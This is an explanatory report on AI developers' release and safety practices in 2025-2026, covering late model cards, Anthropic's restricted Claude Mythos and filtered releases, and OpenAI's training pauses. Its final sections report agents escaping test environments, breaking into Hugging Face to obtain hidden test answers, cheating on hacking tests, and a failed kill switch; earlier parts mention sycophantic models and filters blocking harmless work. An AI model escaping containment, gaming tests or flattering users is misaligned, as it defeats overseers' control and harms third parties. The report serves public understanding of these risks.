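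On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, then head of product for Gemini, had given TechCrunch a fuller defence, which TIME describes. Doshi said that the release was "experimental" and that Google would first offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish the card at the full launch. The release was already too wide for that plan, which would be reasonable for a model with a few thousand users. Days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying that it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

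The first card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported some routine safety scores and the model's results on 12 benchmarks, with rivals' scores for most of them. It gave no results for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager", according to Fortune. Google told the magazine that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

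On 28 April, 34 days after the launch, Google published the detailed results. The 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had not reached any of Google's capability thresholds, but had set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks. Google sets this warning at a lower level to spot when a model is approaching a threshold. In one set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it was responding by testing more often and speeding up its protections.

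Google's framework did not require it to hold back a model that had only set off the warning, so an earlier card would probably not have changed the launch. But network defenders would have learned what to expect while the model was still new.

It is also unclear when Google finished the dangerous-capability tests. The April card listed them among evaluations "held prior to release". By May Google had dropped those words and explained that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had already made it confident that the new one was unlikely to reach a threshold. If the tests were complete on 25 March, Google could have published a summary that day with some staff time. If they weren't, Google relied on Gemini 2.0's results when it released the new model, and waiting for the tests could have delayed the launch by up to a month.

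On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they said Google had broken its Seoul pledge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had worked. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the model's outside testers. But it said it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the public release.

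Google's best defence is that the promises Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for a report. By that reading Google kept its word, though a report that arrives a month late is much less useful to people deciding whether to trust a model. TIME notes that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same gap as for Google's first card. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". That argument fits the version of the White House pledge that OpenAI signed in July 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best.

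### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, its chatbot had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that it had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix it, but nobody mentioned the episode in the hour-long launch event, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Musk did find time to describe Grok 4 as "better than Ph.D. level".

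xAI published no system card with the model and gave no reason. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities but did not share the results, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". A researcher at OpenAI made a similar complaint, and remarked that even the Chinese company DeepSeek published such cards, according to Futurism. Both critics worked for competitors, but their main point was easy to check and xAI did not dispute it.

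Users soon found two faults in Grok 4. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the previous week's jokes and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion on a subject, it looked up what Musk had said about it. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Both faults came from the model's tendency to search for facts about itself, which testers could easily have missed. But after the previous version's public failure, spending a few days asking Grok about its identity and opinions would have been an obvious precaution.

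xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. Readers may have waited even longer, because TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release a safety report. The results were far from routine. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered between 60% and 71% of the questions correctly, depending on the version, against 22% for human experts. xAI called the model's biology skills its "area of highest concern". It said that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that with its safeguards the overall risk was low.

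The card doesn't establish that Grok 4 had those safeguards in July. xAI reported that the model answered almost no harmful requests, and credited much of this to rules in its standing instructions. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, the company apparently added its rules against misuse only in late August. If so, people who used Grok 4 in its first six weeks had a less protected model than the one in the card, which would be a more serious failure than publishing the card late. xAI has not reported how many harmful requests that earlier version would have answered.

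xAI published a new safety framework in August and soon broke its terms with its next coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

### The case for releasing early

The argument for releasing models quickly is better than these episodes make it look. No company can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, so some faults will appear only in use. Small, frequent updates should make those faults easier to find and reverse. Delay also keeps a better model from people who would benefit from it.

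OpenAI argues in its account of the flattering update that tests can't catch everything, and it is right. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a fault seriously affects one user in 10,000. A trial with 20,000 people would produce about two cases, which engineers might dismiss as bad luck, while a full release would produce about 50,000, which would be hard to miss.

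With a full release, OpenAI finds the fault by hurting 50,000 people. If it gave the update to 1% of its users first, it would expect about 500 cases, which is still enough to notice. So the need to learn from real use is a good reason to release a model in stages, but a weak one to give it to everyone within two days. The early trials with volunteers that OpenAI promised are a step towards staged release, though volunteers may not be the people most likely to ask a chatbot for help in a crisis.

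The claim about small updates also holds up fairly well. OpenAI recognised the problem two days after finishing the rollout and could restore the old version in about a day. But the update combined several changes that had looked good separately, which made the cause harder to identify. OpenAI might have found the fault sooner if it had released the changes one at a time.

Learning from release works much less well for the dangers that safety frameworks cover. People noticed the flattery because it appeared in their own conversations, but they would not see a model helping a stranger plan a cyberattack. The warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking skills and the worrying biology scores for Grok 4 both came from deliberate tests. Withdrawing a model also doesn't help much if somebody has already saved instructions it gave for making a weapon.

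Delaying a release can have a large cost. Suppose 500 million people would each value an update at one cent a day. Holding it back for a week costs them $35 million. If the extra week has a 5% chance of catching a serious fault, the delay is worthwhile only if that fault would do more than $700 million of harm, or $1.40 per user. Under these assumptions, a company that delayed every minor update might well do more harm than good.

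But if the experts' unease raises the chance of catching a serious fault to 30%, the delay is worthwhile when the fault would do more than about $117 million of harm, or 23 cents per user. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025. It had good general reasons to release quickly, but its experts' unease was a specific reason to wait.

None of these arguments justifies releasing a model without its safety report. If Google and xAI had finished their tests before launch, as they said or implied, publishing the results would not have kept anyone from using the models. Knowing which dangers the companies had tested for would also have helped outsiders learn more from the models' early use.

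### System cards and outside testing in 2026

Developers now normally publish system cards, but some cards still come out after the model. Several developers released models in the first days of September 2026. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found that most of these models came with some combination of safety tests, benchmark results and technical reports, but that these were hard to compare because companies often test different things or run the same test in different ways.

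xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is the clearest recent case of a late card. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and its card is dated 14 July. OpenAI, by contrast, had a detailed card for GPT-5.6 when that model became generally available the same week, as Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, points out. The table compares the gaps.

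| Model | Public launch | First card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days, and 34 for detailed results |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |

The delay fell from 42 days to six, but California law now requires large developers to publish their safety summaries by the time of release. A late summary, which only went against custom in 2025, could therefore bring a fine in 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken the law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

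The new card also shows how much freedom a developer has in describing its results. In its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI reported a score of 65.5% on the same virology benchmark and called the model's knowledge of biology "solid but sub-threshold". A year earlier it had treated similar scores as its greatest concern. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 test left out questions with images, but the tone changed much more than the scores did. SpaceXAI also wrote that the card's main purpose was to show where the model was most useful, which is closer to marketing than to safety reporting.

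OpenAI now documents small changes more fully than it did in April 2025, when it didn't announce the update that made GPT-4o flatter people. On 7 October 2026 it published a safety card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an incremental update to two of its models, with sections on mental health, hallucinations and deceiving users. The card is reasonable evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to communicate better, but it can't show whether an uneasy tester could now stop a launch.

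Late reports matter more as releases speed up. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, three weeks after version 3.7, and it was the fourth Flash model in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). At that pace, a model card published 22 days after release, as one was in 2025, would describe a model that Google had already replaced. Google has, however, repeatedly delayed its largest model, Gemini Pro.

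Much less is public about how long outside testers get with a model before launch. They reportedly had less than a week with o3, but that report dates from April 2025, and there seems to be no comparable figure for the leading models of 2026. California's disclosure law sets no minimum testing period, so a company could give testers two days and still comply.

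## Models held back from the public: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Google and xAI released models before publishing the safety results, whereas OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 published long accounts of models that most people couldn't use. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they feared misuse, and critics accused both of seeking attention.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fairly convincing English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others, so it released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

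By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions. Its research partners had found some reasons to worry, for example that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay worked, or that nobody could spot the fakes.

Several researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. The publicity was useful to OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But it eventually gave the full model away, as a company worried about misuse might do after seeing little of it.

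OpenAI's delay kept a full-size version of GPT-2 from the public for about six months. In August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to release to the public. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

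Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It also wrote many exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so other companies' models were likely to acquire them too.

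The company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Describing most of the flaws would have helped attackers, so the company instead published a cryptographic hash for many of them, a kind of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the company had the details in April.

Outsiders also found the model unusually capable. In a May update, Anthropic reported that the model was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

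### Who got access

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Most security researchers and smaller companies got no access, though they depend on much of the same software.

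Anthropic then widened access in steps. In early June it announced that 150 more organisations would join, according to SC Media. On 9 June it gave the partners an improved version, Mythos 5. On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its best models with fewer filters.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A head start protects people only if somebody fixes the flaws the model finds. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, but they had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

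In November a harsh assessment by the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

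Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard for the same date, 2 November, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger.

The difference matters for VulnCheck's claim that repairs had almost stopped, with only 15 new fixes since September. An earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. The total therefore rose by 208 in about two months, so repairs were slow but had not stopped.

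VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings instead duplicated its own other findings. That is less worrying for security, but it means Anthropic had been sending maintainers the same problems more than once.

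Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered VulnCheck directly, and it had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. It does accept part of the criticism, since it says on its dashboard that human checking is the rate-limiting step and that many confirmed flaws are still unreported.

The quality of the reports is also a problem. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, and rated another six as low severity. Each false alarm takes up time a volunteer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

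Cornelißen points out that both counts leave out most of what the partners fix in their own products. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs to Firefox, more than VulnCheck's total. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it some reason to be provocative, but nobody outside the partner companies can check how much the private part of the project achieved.

### How the filters made a public version possible

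On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with extra filters, which extend the classifiers Anthropic had added to earlier models such as Claude Opus 4. According to SC Media, the first stage screens the model's internal activity while it processes a request, and the second makes the final decision on anything the first flags. If the filters block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

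A request that the filters catch can therefore produce nothing worse than what anyone could already get from Opus 4.8. This lets a company release a model earlier, because it doesn't have to remove the dangerous knowledge or decide exactly which requests are harmful. It can start with a very broad filter and narrow it later. Anthropic did this with Fable, writing that it had prioritized a quick, safe release over precise filters.

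The table compares what the filters allow in each model.

| Model | Who can use it | Requests about hacking | Requests about biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Approved organisations | Answers them for Glasswing partners | Filtered, except for selected researchers |
| Fable 5 at launch | Everyone | Passes them to Opus 4.8, including searches for flaws | Passes most of them to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Everyone | Searches source code for flaws, but passes exploit-writing and penetration testing to Opus 4.8 | Answers them, with filters like those of Opus 4.8 |
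| Opus 5.5 | Everyone | Same policy as Opus 5 | Passes risky areas such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5 |

Fable 5 also has a filter against distillation, which means training a rival model on its answers. Another limit made it give worse help with some AI research, and at first Anthropic did not show this limit to users. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic quickly agreed to notify people whenever the limit applied. The backlash was reasonable, because a researcher who doesn't know that the model's help is limited may draw wrong conclusions from its work.

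Anthropic says the filters interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of those interruptions probably affect innocent people. If the filters stop 50,000 of every million sessions, and 1,000 of the million are malicious, then at least 49,000 of the stopped sessions are harmless. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

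Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose, so that someone who finds a small gap in the filters will usually reach only those and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Outsiders in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful help, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

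Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded on 12 June by barring foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable became available again on 1 July. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 in this way after releasing the weights, because people who had downloaded them would still have had them.

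Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. It still trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. On these facts, the filter inconvenienced programmers and gave the public very little protection, though it may have been necessary to get the model back on sale.

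### Claude Opus 5.5

The filters allowed Anthropic to release Opus 5.5 to the public on 22 September with hacking skills it had withheld in April. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as about as good as Fable 5.1 at most tasks and 40% cheaper to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

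Much of the protection comes from the filters, because the model is very capable and fairly likely to help attackers. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the filters, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and it was also the most helpful with legitimate security work. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while it tried to reduce false alarms.

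Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes several ways this inconveniences legitimate users. The filters check files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a document can trigger them. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the same passage can then trigger the filters again. Software developers who build on Claude get no substitute answer unless they set up the switch themselves.

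Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has answered, even if the user is a toxicologist. It charges separately for the weaker model's reply. The company says the first charge discourages coordinated attacks on the filters and applies only where false alarms are rarest. It doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked before the model starts to answer.

Researchers can apply for lighter filters, but verification favours people with an employer and paperwork. The help page lists Opus 5.5 as unavailable to verified security professionals, but it is probably out of date, since the October announcement includes the model.

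Filters can improve, at least by Anthropic's own measure. The company expected Opus 5 to interrupt users about 85% less often than Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. If Fable 5 interrupted 5% of sessions, Opus 5 would interrupt fewer than 1%. But Anthropic is also adding the filters to cheaper models as those become more capable. Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, was the first of its mid-priced models to have the hacking limits (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*).

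### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Fear of misuse explains much of what Anthropic did. It said in April that a wider release depended on better safeguards, and in the month before Fable's launch it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Its choice of partners also fits the aim of giving defenders a head start, since a flaw that Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes no longer threatens their many users.

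On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released such a model to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic may have finished the necessary work in that time, but it never said in advance what result would count as strong enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it met its standard or lowered it.

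A shortage of computing power probably contributed to the delay. When Anthropic released Fable in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. It would presumably have struggled to offer Mythos Preview to everyone in April. But capacity was still short in June, so the delay can't have ended because the shortage did. It may have ended because Fable was a cheaper model, which Anthropic priced 60% below Mythos Preview.

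A wish to charge a few customers high prices is a weaker explanation for the limited release. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. A job with a million of each would have cost $150, against $60 with Fable, a model of the same class. But a company that wanted to profit from scarcity would not have given away up to $100 million in credits and then sold Fable to everyone nine weeks later. Fable was twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so the company had a strong financial reason to sell it widely.

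The remaining explanation is publicity. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign", given how little evidence came with it. He notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. This could mean the flaws weren't very useful to criminals, or that defenders repaired them in time. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but the results from Mozilla and the AI Security Institute make it hard to believe the danger was invented.

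The decision delayed general sales of Anthropic's best model by about nine weeks. Anthropic hasn't estimated the lost revenue, and the credits cost it less than their list price. The limit on Mythos without the hacking filters has lasted longer. Eight months after the April announcement, Anthropic still offers that version only to organisations it has approved.

### How much time the limits bought

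Anthropic had almost no head start over rivals in finding ordinary software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement (Digital Applied, 2026). In Anthropic's June tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 both found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Kimi K2.7 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models for anyone to download.

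The lead in difficult attacks lasted longer. On 30 June Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests a lead of at least 12 weeks. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and Mythos 5 was somewhat stronger than the April version, so a rival might already have matched the earlier model. In May Anthropic expected many others to have such models soon.

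Anthropic itself also gave up part of the head start. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds flaws at close to the rate of Mythos 5, and its filters let anyone search source code for them. Anthropic allows these searches because they help defenders, and still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, a method attackers use more. But attackers can get open-source code too, so they can find a flaw with Opus 5 and then write the exploit themselves or with a less restricted model.

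Maintainers can't repair flaws nearly as fast as the models find them. Between late August and early November, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by about three a day. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take four years, even if no more were reported. Some are false alarms or too minor to matter. Still, if an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in January 2027, nine months after the announcement, maintainers would have patched only about 830 by then.

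From January, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, down from the usual 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline should push maintainers to work faster, but it won't give them more people. A longer limited release would have helped open-source software mainly if somebody had also paid for more repairs, and Anthropic's donations came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits for using the model.

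## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its newest models, a more unusual step than Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public while it went on building more capable models. Both times, a model had recently escaped from the environment meant to contain it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company already had a written policy that could require a halt, but the policy only partly explains the pauses.

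### The Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and still seems to be current. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two capability thresholds for each.

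| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
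| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model and, for weapons and hacking, have safeguards against misuse before release | Halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards, then apply them throughout development |

A High rating for hacking also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. OpenAI had treated some of its models as High for hacking since February 2026, so this rule was already in force that summer, though a test might not count as large-scale use.

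The promise to halt at the Critical level is demanding, but OpenAI decides when it has met the condition for continuing. It also writes the Critical standard and has not promised to publish it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it sets no level of confidence that the safeguards must reach.

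The promise may not be legally binding either. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach but included practices beyond what the law requires.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must still announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. For example, if a rival released a model that was very good at hacking and had no filters, OpenAI might stop vetting its own model's users but keep its filters.

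Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even if it never uses this clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this. Anthropic made a comparable change in February 2026, when it made its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. OpenAI did not cite its clause in its public explanations of the August pause or the release that followed.

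### The break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings before it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Scientific American, an agent escaped an environment meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that "rogue" fits the agent if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than developing malicious goals.

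The agents were running without their usual restrictions on hacking. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for this, because its framework calls for testing versions that rarely refuse, in case an attacker finds a way around the refusals. But this makes testing one of the riskiest times to run a model, and the company has to rely on isolation and monitoring instead of refusals. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that those products were better protected than the models its researchers were testing.

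Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw messages that set out the employees' concerns, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI's staff had made a similar complaint about the rushed tests of GPT-4o two years before.

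*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the company's technical report of 26 August, which acknowledged that its models had been exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments for weeks before the breach. OpenAI has admitted to missing several of these signs, and it failed to act on them.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group blames the break-in on the company's decisions to disable the agents' restrictions and to give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit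 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers and from business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. If it wins, some of OpenAI's voluntary precautions could in effect become compulsory. The case may also test a California law, signed in 2025, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

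### The August pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed this again in a more limited form, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives no dates for this pause, but Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it began in July.

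Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. Staff had already said at a security conference that week that OpenAI was slowing its tests while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company now also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, or at least disclosed the hold for the first time.

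The table shows what stopped in both pauses and when it resumed.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers with code execution or internet tools | Gradually, starting soon after the July break-in |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
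| Some smaller experimental training runs | After 1 September |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, after an escape on 20 September | 1 October |

Much work continued in August. OpenAI did smaller-scale training and tests to check its new safeguards, and prepared Astra for release. But its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*).

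OpenAI's new safeguards isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from the company's other systems. They also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its existing model. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble, and more powerful systems investigate what they find. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the problem looks like a serious security breach, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore have up to an hour to do damage after the system detects a problem, and agents work much faster than people.

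### Astra's rating and release

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It also said in the post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the public learned of the Critical rating only once OpenAI was ready to release the model.

OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down before it was sure of the rating, since waiting for certainty would have been more dangerous. But nobody outside the company could check whether it met the condition for continuing development. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still promising an update, and it seems not to have published one before rating Astra Critical.

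Some of OpenAI's best evidence for Astra's safety came from a test based on the July break-in. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but a model that cheats 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never cheating in 100 runs. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so Astra may not behave as well in real work.

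OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. As Anthropic had done with Mythos, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it planned to admit more defenders later. It also warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this work could include long tasks unrelated to security.

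### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, another model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it was an internal research model in a restricted training environment and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

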